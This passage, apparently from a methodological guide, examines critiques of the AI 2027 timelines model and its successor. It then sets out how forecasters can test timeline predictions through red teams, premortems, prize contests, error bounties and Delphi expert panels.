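4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. In general, the horizon becomes infinite after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the reduction, here 4.5 ÷ 0.1. After t months it is

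15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6,

and beyond 45 months the formula stops making sense. When titotal entered the year 2030, the answer was a complex number.

Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed the problem within weeks of publication. Johnson reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The arithmetic shows why:

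| Start and target | Doublings | Time if each is 10% faster | Time at a steady 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months of work | 45.8 | just under 45 months | 206 months |

These times leave out the further speedup the model adds as AI helps with AI research. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 15 months on the superexponential curve, but over 13 years at a steady rate. This difference is probably why the median in Johnson's test moved to 2035 while the peak stayed where it was.

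The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* summarised Johnson's complaint as being that the model's curve would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted that its "quick-and-dirty" implementation of the curve doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. But it argued that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because neither the data nor the theoretical arguments suggest superexponential growth at that level, while both make it a real possibility for the AI of 2025. The team also had a second version of the model, which depended less on the curve and had influenced its views more.

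This answer works well for nanoseconds. Many useful formulas break down outside the range they were made for, and titotal accepted that a curve of this kind could be a reasonable approximation over a short period. The answer is weaker for the second row of the table, where the inputs are the authors' own. Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the target by a factor of 80. That disagreement changes the result by 28 months at a steady rate but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve, so a large difference of opinion about what a superhuman coder needs barely affects the result.

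The result depends instead on the first doubling time and the 10%. The authors gave the doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite point anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. They gave the 10% no range and didn't explain why they chose it. At 5% the infinite point would be 90 months away, and at 20% it would be 22.5 months away. The caption of a graph that the team used to publicise the forecast gave the figure as 15%, which would put the infinite point at 30 months.

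### What else titotal found

titotal is a computational physicist and was used to reading simulations. The model's code ran to only about 300 lines. *AI 2027*'s supplement had almost no equations, so titotal worked them out from the code and published the results in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One test was to run the model backwards. The code's equation for how much AI speeds up AI research gave a speedup of about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. Extended back to 2022, it gave about 0.66, which implied that AI research in 2025 was already going some 66% faster than three years earlier. Jurkovic's estimate in the supplement was 3% to 30%. For the equation to match that estimate, titotal calculated, a superhuman coder would have to speed up research by a factor of about 1.17, making it only 17% faster.

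titotal also looked into the version that the authors preferred, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts by estimating when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon trend up to a lower target than before, and adds about two years for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which put the first step between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation didn't use this curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

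titotal first called this a falsehood, then found that the write-up did list the hand-set ranges in a table, and apologised. The complaint that remained was that readers would naturally assume the data on the page had gone into the model.

The broadest objection was that the data could support almost any forecast. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points in METR's trend. Both fitted very closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. For each of six curves of this general kind, none of which titotal endorsed, there was a plausible excuse for ignoring the points that didn't fit. Their predictions for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

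### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland replied for both himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 under the project's programme of rewards for finding mistakes, and accepted several points:

- The graph that the team had been sharing didn't resemble typical runs of the model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.
- One of the supplement's arguments for superexponential growth was wrong. It said that companies now release models sooner after training them, which should make the true trend steeper. titotal pointed out that if older models had sat unreleased for longer, the true trend was flatter than the release dates suggest.
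- The dates for RE-Bench didn't fit well with the time horizon trend, and the benchmark perhaps didn't belong in the model.
- The write-up should have made clear that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement, and that even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially once AI speeds up research.

They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland's revised model put the probability at roughly 25% to 40%. Someone who was sure that time horizons have no built-in tendency to grow superexponentially, but accepted the rest of the model, should still put it above 10%. On these figures, a reader who rejects the disputed curve should think 2027 considerably less likely but can still take it seriously.

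The two also defended using guesses where there are no data. They would have liked more evidence for each part of the model, but couldn't get it without leaving out factors they thought mattered a lot. They also had a good answer to titotal's criticism about RE-Bench. titotal had mocked the assumption that scores would level off well above the best human's, and had shown that an unrestricted fit levels off near the scores AI had already reached. But the benchmark's own reference solutions score about twice that high, so better scores are clearly possible, and a forecaster has to assume some ceiling.

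They argued for the superexponential curve on the grounds that going from 100-year projects to 1,000-year projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should get easier, especially at long horizons. They admitted that their exact formula was fairly arbitrary. titotal doubted the whole idea, arguing that an amateur can get through a week's programming job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience. titotal added that today's AI learns from examples, which are much scarcer for long projects.

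At first they said that the critique wouldn't move their median much. Lifland later added a note saying that the resulting corrections plausibly would.

### Whether the least bad model is good enough

Lifland and Kokotajlo also said that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged others to do better. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from, gave other forecasters something to build on, and allowed titotal to find the mistakes.

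On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West questioned titotal's standard that models should have strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on them. West asked which timelines model met that standard. People have to make decisions somehow, and West saw no reason to trust an intuition more than a model just because nobody had written the intuition down.

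Gregory Lewis answered that people should use a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give this one very little weight. Another commenter argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Politicians across Europe justified austerity with a paper that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error.

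A critic on LessWrong objected that readers had mistaken the team's graphs for simple extensions of an existing trend. The critic argued that such an extension is some evidence about the future even if its author has no judgement, whereas a curve adjusted until it feels right mostly reflects its author's intuition. The critic gave weight to the team's intuitions but thought the graphs added little to them. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason for distrust, though he thought METR's data supported the model more than the critic allowed. He was considering a prominent disclaimer but hesitated because it might lead readers outside the community to dismiss the model altogether. He added that this might be motivated reasoning.

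Being the least bad model available is a good reason for a model to be published and consulted, but it doesn't justify a narrow range of dates. The supplement gave some indication of how wide the range should be, since FutureSearch's forecasters put their own parameters into the same model and got a median of 2032, four or five years later than the original parameters did.

### The December 2025 model

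At the end of 2025 the team replaced its model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still starts from METR's time horizons, but it ties their growth to "effective compute" (the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in algorithms) instead of calendar time. Progress can therefore slow down if chips, money or researchers run short, and speed up if AI takes over research. The model also covers two later stages, in which AI first learns to choose good experiments and then improves itself without human help.

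With every input at its median and superexponential growth in both models, the old one had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year later |
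| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The largest item came from two mistakes and a change of judgement. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, as if new ideas never got harder to find. The forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this. The code also had a bug in how it filled in the speedup between the AI of 2025 and a superhuman coder, and the forecasters had chosen a more optimistic method for this than the one they would later use.

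This was the part of the model that titotal had run backwards in June. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had time to look into that section of the critique and probably wouldn't, partly because it dealt with the original version. They also said the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable. titotal had shown that this part's outputs contradicted the authors' own beliefs, but hadn't identified the bug or noticed that the model left out the difficulty of finding ideas. Someone who followed up on the contradiction might have found both mistakes months earlier.

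It is hard to say how much of the change critics caused. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland credited Johnson with pointing out some problems and leading him to notice others, and said the team had adjusted the model in response to some of titotal's points. In July 2025, a month after the critique, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to corrections to the model and partly to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The December announcement doesn't credit any critic with the two-year item. Criticism probably caused some of the early corrections and encouraged the rebuild, but the team itself found the mistakes with the largest effects.

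The new model kept the feature critics disliked most, superexponential growth in time horizons. Lifland's probability that growth is superexponential rose from 45% in the old model to about 90% in the new one, but the strength of the effect now has a wide range. At the weak end, each doubling takes 99% as much effective compute, in orders of magnitude, as the one before, which in practice is hardly different from steady growth.

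Lifland's main reason is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another physicist disputed this, arguing that a software engineer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that is reliable on ten-year tasks is already superhuman with a finite horizon. Chess programs, for example, overtook people long ago and still don't solve infinitely long puzzles.

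Kokotajlo replied with a simple graph of what a person and an AI can each achieve against the time they spend on a task. The AI starts out ahead, but the person's line is steeper, and the point where the lines cross is the AI's time horizon. If the AI's line becomes as steep as the person's, they stop crossing and the horizon is infinite. The physicist objected that nobody's output rises in a straight line forever. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the graph works with curved lines too. He also said it was reasonable to assume steady growth with a lower target, and pointed out that readers can enter that view on the model's website.

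The choice still changes the forecast by years. Assuming steady growth, with his other settings unchanged, moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030. A reader who tried steady growth with the website's default settings got 2042.

The new model has had less outside checking. In January 2026 titotal was reluctant to go through another version before it had been tested against data, noting that METR's plain exponential had held up better than the superexponential forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provided some of the missing scrutiny. It simplified the model and found that the model's conclusions were fairly robust to the change, which partly answers the complaint that complexity was hiding the assumptions. It also found that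 the largest uncertainties are how to measure progress in algorithms, which is probably the input that misled Cotra, and how effective compute translates into automation of real work.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, so it may turn out to have been nearly right about the date despite errors that shifted its forecast by years. Critics who find a flaw in a model have shown that it doesn't support its date, but they still have to argue separately that the date is too early or too late.

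### A reviewer's checklist

Most of these checks need no special knowledge of AI, and several take less than an hour if the code is public.

- **Who read which part?** Ask the author for a list of reviewers with the sections each one read and the questions each one answered. Look for at least one person who examined the structure of the model and didn't also supply its numbers.
- **What happens at extreme inputs?** Make the starting point absurdly low, then the target absurdly high. If the date barely moves, find out which parameter is holding it in place. Then try the same test with values that real people defend.
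- **Which parameters have no range?** List every number that stays the same in all runs, then give each one a range and run the model again. Do the same for the shape of each curve, which authors often treat as settled.
- **Does it work backwards?** Start the model a few years in the past and compare the result with what happened, or with what the author says happened.
- **Do the data affect the answer?** Change or delete a data set that the write-up discusses. If the output stays the same, the data only informed somebody's guess.
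- **Did the model produce the belief, or only check it?** Ask what the author believed before building it, and what result would have changed their mind.

The *AI 2027* team and people close to it gave different answers to the last question. Habryka saw the timelines supplement as a rough sanity check on a view that the team had reached in other ways. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the supplement. The team had chosen 2027 because it was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a very crude early version of the model. Later modelling helped push his median to 2028, and if it had made 2027 look implausible, the team would have rewritten the story.

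A reviewer who hears an answer like this and wants to change the forecaster's mind should spend time on the general arguments as well as the model. The model moved Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year, so its flaws matter, but most of his confidence in an early date came from the general arguments.

Authors can make the question easier to answer by writing down their inputs before they see what date those inputs produce. Lifland did this for part of the new model. He recorded how hard he thought it would be for AI to get from one time horizon to another, without knowing what his estimates implied for the curve, and then chose the parameter that best fitted them.

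## Appointing red teams and paying for criticism

Volunteers who chose for themselves what to check found the mistakes in the *AI 2027* model. An author who can't count on volunteers can appoint a red team, a few people whose job is to find faults in the forecast, or offer to pay anyone who finds one.

### Running a red team

Timeline forecasting has no standard red-team procedure, but the reviews of *AI 2027* and of Cotra's report suggest what one should include.

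1. The author and the team agree in writing which claim to attack, such as "the median for the Automated Coder is 2030", and how many hours to spend on it. The team should examine the structure of the model as well as its parameters.
2. The author hands over the model, its code and data, and a list of every number that somebody chose by judgement.
3. Someone other than the author picks the team. At least one member already has a very different forecast, and nobody on it works for the author or hopes for a grant from them. Members get the same fee whatever they conclude.
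4. Before the team starts, the author records the current forecast and names a few findings that would move it by two years or more.
5. The team ranks the faults by how far each one moves the date, then gives its own probability distribution for the same milestone.
6. The author answers every point in writing, gives a revised forecast, and publishes the team's report and the answers together.

Red teams will want to skip the fifth step, since finding a fault is easier than making a forecast. But suppose a team finds three faults, and correcting them moves the median two years later, one year earlier and half a year earlier, respectively. The report will look damning, although the corrected median is only six months later than the original. A team that thinks the model is worthless can still give a number by spreading its own probability over a much wider range of dates.

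An independent red team is hard to assemble because few people can read a timelines model quickly, and many of them know each other. Pairing one of them with an outsider who builds models for a living, such as an economist or a physicist, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Sincere and appointed critics

It matters whether critics believe what they are arguing. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the group's view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such advocates with sincere dissenters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some groups, one member argued for a minority position they really held. In others, an appointed devil's advocate argued for it, and the group either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it contradicted the role.

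The sincere dissenter prompted more and better thinking than any of the three kinds of advocate. This was true even when the group knew the advocate believed the argument, so the appointment itself seems to make people take an objection less seriously. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

An appointed critic is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined laboratory experiments on two methods. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks a recommendation without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, the critic builds a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both. Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. The results for dialectical inquiry were too mixed to show a clear advantage.

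This counts against the rule that a red team must supply its own forecast, since that rule makes the team's work more like dialectical inquiry. However, an experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gives the rule some support. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than discussion aimed at consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out good assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which may be one reason friendly communities seldom use the other two methods.

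In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the members of a group imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who had to explain an event as though it had definitely happened gave longer and more concrete explanations. It made little difference whether they placed the event in the past or the future. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations were correct, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

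Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. This is useful if people start out overconfident, but a premortem could also lower justified confidence.

Like the groups in these experiments, people discussing AI timelines often lean towards a shared view and can't look up the answer. But the participants typically had a short session and no reputation at stake, while a red team can spend weeks with the code. Most of the results also concern ideas, decisions or confidence rather than the accuracy of predictions. Some of the experiments in Schwenk's meta-analysis did score predictions, but people made them from a few numerical cues, and the experimenters already knew the answers.

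A forecast can be too late or too early, so it needs two premortems. A forecaster with a median of 2032 might first explain why the milestone arrived in 2028, then why it still hadn't arrived in 2045. They should write down their probabilities before they start, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought it more likely that he would win than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

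### The red-teaming of Karnofsky's timelines

In September 2021 Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky summarised nine pieces of research in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, and gave his own forecast for transformative AI. He hoped that posting an answer that might be wrong would prompt someone to find the flaw. Grilo and Holm (2022) looked for flaws in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, as part of a programme called the Red Team Challenge. They concentrated on the three pieces that gave dates: a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's report, and a report in which Tom Davidson reasons mainly from how long people have been trying to build such AI and how much effort they have put in.

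| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky | Survey | Cotra | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | 25% | 18% | 8% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 49% | over 50% | under 18% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 69% | 80% | 18% |

Weighting the three sources equally would give a probability of about 40% for 2060, so Karnofsky had either given Davidson's report very little weight or relied on something else. Grilo and Holm recommended that he state the weights. They also fitted curves to the sources' figures for 2036 and 2100 and combined them in several ways. All ten resulting curves gave a probability of 42% or less for 2060.

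They still concluded that 50% was reasonable, partly because the curves were least reliable in the middle. The survey gives some support for this, since their curves for it gave 41% or 42% for 2060, while the survey itself gave 49%.

The exercise mostly tested whether Karnofsky's forecast followed from its sources, and six of the nine pieces came from his own organisation. Grilo and Holm listed the experts who had reviewed the Open Philanthropy reports and judged them credible, but didn't analyse what those experts had written. They suggested looking at other forecasts and at recent AI progress, without working out how much either would change the date.

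They noticed that Metaculus's median for AGI had moved from 2055 to 2040 in the nine months since Karnofsky published, but used this only to argue that his later date was unlikely to encourage a race to build AI. They could also have asked whether forecasters had learned something that should move his date too.

Karnofsky responded to an earlier version by adding a footnote explaining why one of the reports hadn't gone through review. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also checked Grilo and Holm's own work, and within four hours pointed out that they had swapped two of Cotra's medians in a table.

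Karnofsky's forecast has since changed much more than the red team suggested it should. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he put the probability of transformative AI above 50% by about 2031, almost thirty years earlier than in his previous forecast. The red team might have questioned the sources' shared assumptions if it had included someone with a much earlier forecast and had to defend its own number.

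### Three contests

The first of three large contests, in 2022, invited criticism of effective altruism in general. The organisers budgeted $100,000, with top prizes of $20,000, according to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*. They eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. Most of the judges came from within the movement, and some worked for organisations that the entries criticised, though they recused themselves in several of those cases.

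One of the top prizes went to the review of Cotra's report that questioned whether existing AI designs could become AGI. The judges thought it raised central problems but complained that it gave little help to people who have to act on some view of timelines.

The clearest recorded change of mind concerned deworming charities. One contest entry, which received a $1,000 honourable mention, argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell had ignored that the benefits of deworming fade over time. GiveWell replied that including this would cut its estimate of the charities' cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, the change would have reduced the $55 million that went to deworming since late 2019 by $2 million to $8 million.

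The Future Fund, a charity that gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed the probabilities behind the fund's grants, and the fund promised to pay anyone who changed them enough. The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who helped run the fund and put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20%.

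The prizes imply how strong an argument had to be. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the larger of the old and new odds by the smaller shows how strongly the argument has to favour one answer over the other:

| New probability of AGI by 2043 | Prize | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 3% | $1.5 million | about 8 to 1 against |
| 10% | $500,000 | 2.25 to 1 against |
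| 45% | $500,000 | about 3.3 to 1 in favour |
| above 75% | $1.5 million | 12 to 1 in favour |

The easiest way to win a large prize was therefore to argue that AGI would arrive later. Beckstead put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 60%, and the fund offered a prize only for arguments that lowered that estimate.

The fund's staff planned to judge the entries themselves. This gave them a reason not to change their minds, since admitting a large change would cost at least $500,000. As a check, a panel of superforecasters could recommend awards for entries the staff had wrongly passed over. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake.

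FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the deadline, and the fund's team resigned, so the check was never tested. Beckstead told entrants they were very unlikely to be paid and suggested they submit their work to a new contest at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe if it arrives (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). An anonymous panel of its employees judged the essays, giving two thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying concepts. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so an essay that convinced them all of 25% would have raised some estimates and lowered others while leaving the panel's average about the same.

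The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that first prizes of $50,000 went to an essay on financial markets and to one arguing that human evolution is no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. Five of the six winners wrote about risk, which disappointed an entrant who had expected three prizes to go to essays on timelines.

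The essay on markets was the exception. It argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less, because they expected to be either rich or dead, and interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so either AI was far off or the markets were wrong. Several commenters were surprised that the essay won. One thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett saw value in checking such an obvious claim precisely, but doubted the mechanism, since investors excited about AI might save more and push rates down.

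Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of this essay but hadn't thought to enter it, which he regretted after seeing the results. A contest could pay for replies as well as arguments by publishing a shortlist of entries and keeping some of the money for the best rebuttal.

When a commenter asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". They had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion the judges disagreed with. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found convincing, so most of the effort would probably be wasted. If each judge had published a probability before and after reading each finalist, readers could have seen which essays had changed the judges' views.

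### Do sponsors pay for criticism they like?

Mowshowitz had made a broader complaint about the 2022 contest in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He thought the contest welcomed attacks on the movement's tactics but treated the movement's basic assumptions as settled. The rules allowed a critical entry to end up agreeing with its target, and they favoured "constructive" entries, which can silence people who see a problem but have no solution. The judges gave the essay $1,000, though many of them disagreed with it. By one forum reader's count, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism itself.

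In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the prize money in the 2023 contest to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, when its views already erred in that direction. He suspected that it wanted to look open to challenge but was comfortable only with challenges that made its own views seem less extreme.

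He is right about the winners, since all six were more sceptical than the sponsor. Schukraft said this was to be expected from a contest for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views, but someone who expected AGI much sooner would also have challenged those views. One commenter regretted that Marius Hobbhahn's essay on why Cotra's method should give shorter timelines had received so little discussion. The essay won nothing and had a single comment.

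Six sceptical winners don't prove that the judges were biased. An unbiased panel would pick six sceptical entries less than 2% of the time if half of the good entries were sceptical, but 18% of the time if three quarters were. Outsiders don't know the actual share, so they can't tell how much of the pattern came from the judges. Another participant in the discussion doubted Yudkowsky's theory because Open Philanthropy had only taken over the idea after FTX collapsed, and didn't seem excited about the entries it received.

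Outside judges are the obvious safeguard against groupthink, and a commenter on the 2023 announcement asked for a broader panel, arguing that foundations normally include only one or two of their own people. Schukraft shared the worry. He expected most entries to come from people with much the same worldview as the staff, and feared that judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he thought outsiders would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view, which the contest was meant to change. Other commenters agreed that only Open Philanthropy could say what had changed its mind.

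This is a good reason to include staff on the panel, but not to exclude outsiders. The Future Fund's plan to let outsiders add awards kept both advantages. It might not have fixed the direction of the criticism, though, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress even more than specialists have. It would help to reserve some prizes for arguments that the forecast is too late and others for arguments that it is too early. A sponsor could also hold back half the money for two years and then give it to the entries that have proved most accurate.

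The main argument for prizes is that they bring in people who would otherwise not write. Beckstead and colleagues wanted to test the idea that experts could easily explain what was wrong with worrying about AI but couldn't be bothered to. Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model for the 2022 contest and won $25,000. In 2023 he won a third prize for an essay on AI risk. He might have written without the money, but he is the kind of critic sponsors should hope to attract.

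Other people would have written their criticism without a prize. The 2022 organisers disqualified about 45 entries, mostly because they were written before the contest opened. The prizes were also small for the work involved. The average entry earned about $350 in 2022 and $1,700 in 2023, which won't persuade a busy professor to spend a month on an essay. The Future Fund's larger prizes might have done so, but it never completed its contest.

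### Contests or bounties

Entries to a narrower prize are easier to judge. In *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*, Arjmand describes a competition in which GiveWell asked only for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. GiveWell received 49 entries and called the contest its most successful effort so far to get criticism from the public. A critic can change one number in a spreadsheet and show how much the result changes, which is much harder to do with an essay about AGI.

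Small bounties pay for each error separately. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 would have paid for 450 awards of $500, the amount titotal received from the AI Futures Project. Critics don't have to compete with each other, and someone who finds a bug can report it in an afternoon. An author can check a claimed bug by rerunning the code, so a sponsor's taste has less influence on who gets paid.

Bounties reward people for finding mistakes inside a model, but the largest disagreements may be about whether to use that model at all. A critic could collect several bounties for errors in Cotra's report without asking whether the human brain is a good guide to AI. A flat rate also encourages people to look for easy errors rather than important ones.

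An author with $10,000 could spend half of it on bounties scaled to each correction's effect on the forecast, perhaps $100 for a correction that changes nothing, $500 for one that moves the median by six months, and $2,000 for one that moves it by two years or more. Someone other than the author should settle disputes. The author could use the other half to hire two people who already disagree with the forecast, one expecting AI much sooner and one much later, to spend a week on the assumptions that no bounty covers.

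## Running a Delphi panel or a repeated expert survey

A Delphi panel collects estimates from a whole group before its members know what the others think. It includes people who would never have posted a comment, whereas red teams and prizes bring out objections from people who want to object or are paid to. Panellists stay anonymous to each other, so nobody has to contradict a friend or a famous forecaster by name.

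Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial that asked experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Dalkey and Helmer wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from the group. Someone testing a timeline forecast instead wants to find out which disagreements survive once people have read each other's reasons, so the procedure needs some changes.

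### How to run a panel

The organiser should be someone other than the forecast's author. They can do most of the work by email.

1. The organiser writes out the milestone, any conditions, and how somebody will decide whether the milestone has arrived. They try the question on two or three outsiders, who explain it back in their own words.
2. They recruit ten to twenty people, including some who expect the milestone very early and some who expect it very late, and write down how they chose them.
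3. Each panellist privately gives the probability that the milestone arrives by each of several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2045. They add their main reasons and rate their own knowledge of the subject.
4. The organiser sends everyone all the estimates and reasons, without names.
5. Panellists reply to the reasons they disagree with and give new estimates. Those who change their estimate say which reason changed it. Those who don't change say why the opposing reasons failed to persuade them.
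6. The organiser stops after a round that brings no new reasons, and after four rounds at the latest.
7. The final report gives each panellist's first and last estimates and explains the differences that remain.

The fifth step differs from the original method by asking everyone for reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a process in which only people outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) have to defend or reconsider their estimates. Someone with an unusual view can then avoid writing a defence by moving towards the middle, while people who started there never have to explain themselves. Asking everyone for reasons removes this incentive to move.

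The stopping rule does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that opinions in RAND's experiments usually moved closer together with every round. An organiser who waits for agreement will therefore probably get it, even if nobody has made a good argument.

### RAND's forecasts of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used Delphi to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, just over half were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

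Members of the science panel, for example, first listed breakthroughs they thought the world needed and could achieve within fifty years. They then spread their probability for each one over a series of periods, and the researchers worked out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance. In the third questionnaire, the researchers told panellists where most answers lay and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they passed on some of those reasons and asked for estimates again.

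Opinions converged when the researchers repeated a question. The final interquartile range was typically about five eighths as wide as the original, though on the automation panel it was 73% as wide.

Some of this convergence probably came from clearer questions. The automation panel began with a vague question about machine intelligence, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The researchers then specified a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median became 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" only meant that the machine could respond to printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

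Other changes are harder to explain. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000. It then moved to 1983 in the last round, even though panellists had read a minority's argument that this would take 50 years or more because research had barely begun and the public would resist. The question's wording and the panel's membership had both changed during the study, so the reason for the shift isn't clear.

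The automation panel did fairly well on looking things up and recording transactions. Its median dates for automated legal searches and for direct links between shops and banks fell between 1974 and 1979, when both were starting to appear. But it also expected office and service automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in those years, and robots to be widely used for housework and refuse collection by 1990. Neither happened, and no machine met the IQ milestone by 2000. AI only came close in the 2020s. The panellists had agreed more in every round, but these forecasts were still wrong by decades.

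Gordon and Helmer thought that many of the questions in their own study, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that two months between rounds was too long. They also partly accepted the objection that focusing on medians was unfair to people with unusual views, who might turn out to be right. They wrote that, in hindsight, they should have insisted on explicit reasons for minority opinions and let the other panellists criticise them, even if this took another round.

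### Does Delphi work?

Ten years later RAND published a much harsher assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman drew on about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found that organisers had no consistent way of choosing experts, and that experts often gave much the same answers as laypeople. Vague questions led to ambiguous results, and panellists made snap judgements on complicated issues. Sackman called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommended that companies and governments drop conventional Delphi until experiments showed that it worked.

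Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. The assessment also didn't compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods, so it doesn't rule out that Delphi is better than holding a meeting, even if it falls well short of the standards for a scientific experiment.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews studies that compared Delphi with ordinary group discussion or with a "statistical group", in which researchers combine people's separate estimates.

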